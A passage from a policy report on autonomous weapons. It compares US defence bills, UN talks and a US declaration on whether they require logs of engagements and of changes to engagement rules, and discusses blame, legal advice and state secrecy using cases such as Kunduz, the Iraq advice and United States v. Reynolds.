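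None of this was law by early December. The House bill stalled on 30 June when members voted down the terms for debating it by 224 to 198, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's was still the committee text, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to be the negotiated bill. The negotiators may have altered or dropped the sections on autonomous weapons, and both chambers and the president still had to approve the bill.

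### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2019 its members endorsed 11 guiding principles that keep humans responsible for decisions to use weapons, require a responsible chain of command, and call for risk assessments throughout design, testing and deployment. The principles also recommend safeguards against hacking and false data, but they do not call for logs of engagements or of changes to engagement rules.

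In 2023 the treaty's members told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument by consensus. The group was due to report to the review conference scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. Any new protocol would bind only the states that later consented to it.

In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which comes somewhat closer to calling for a change record. It asks states to make the documentation of military AI auditable by their own defence staff, and to check that systems that keep learning or updating have not lost critical safety features. The table compares these texts.

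| Text | Records of engagements or incidents | Duties when something changes |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4682 | Target data, decision logic, operator actions; incident repository | Retesting of some weapons after significant updates; retraining |
| Senate committee's defence bill | Target data and logic; incident repository | Updated legal review; no express log of rule changes |
| House defence bill | AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Left to the Pentagon's policy on auditability |
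| UN guiding principles, 2019 | None specified | Risk assessment throughout development and deployment |
| US-led declaration, 2023 | Auditable documentation | Monitoring of systems that keep updating |

None of them expressly requires a record like the one for version 42, which contains each change to an engagement rule with its requester, authority, reasons and times. A bill could require this by adding one sentence: "Decision logic includes every change to a setting that affects target selection, with the person who authorised it and the reason."

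### Blame, candour and secrecy

Records may shift blame to junior staff. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described how people with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A weapon's log makes this more likely because it records the second the operator pressed a button, while the decisions that shaped the shot were spread over months. If there were an engagement log but no change log, the operator would be almost the only person named in the file.

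A complete change record lets investigators look further up the chain of command. The record for version 42, for example, identifies a task force commander who approved the looser limits after seeing the test results. But identifying senior people does not ensure that anyone will act on the information. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military's investigation found that the crew had taken off without the data that would have identified the hospital as protected. Sixteen people, including a general, received disciplinary or administrative measures, but none faced criminal charges. The inquiry extended to people above the crew, but its critics still thought the consequences were too light.

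Permanent records could also make legal advisers less frank. An adviser who expects to hear every doubt read out in court might give advice by telephone, or write only "no legal objection". This is a real risk, but unwritten doubts may not reach the people making the decision. On 7 March 2003 the British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised the prime minister in writing that a reasonable case existed for invading Iraq without a further UN resolution, but that obtaining one would be the safest course. Ten days later he gave Parliament a short statement of his view that omitted those doubts, and the full cabinet never saw the earlier advice. The official inquiry under Sir John Chilcot concluded in 2016 that ministers should have had written advice setting out the uncertainties.

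Forces can keep an adviser's conclusion on record while protecting the discussion that led to it. The change record would contain the final advice and its conditions, because other people act on those. Drafts and exchanges with the commander would stay in a separate file under legal privilege. The US Air Force separates records in a similar way after crashes. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality so that they admit mistakes, and a separate accident board gathers evidence for release and legal proceedings. Kelly's bill models its incident repository on aviation safety reporting and lets operators raise concerns "without fear of reprisal". An operator's confidential report of a near miss would go in that repository, while the log entry for the same event would remain available to investigators.

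Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report, though no judge had read it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment. A federal appeals court still refused to reopen the case in 2005.

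Judges can examine secret records in private, and the Yugoslavia tribunal gave itself that power. In a 1997 dispute with Croatia over documents for the *Blaškić* case, its appeals chamber ruled that a state could not withhold evidence merely by invoking national security. One judge could review sensitive documents behind closed doors and return anything irrelevant. The ICC's treaty gives states more room to refuse, and a court cannot compel a state outside its jurisdiction to produce records. Hashes held by outside bodies can't force a government to produce a record either, but a legislature can do so by making disclosure to a judge or an inspector a condition of fielding the weapon, set before any incident occurs.
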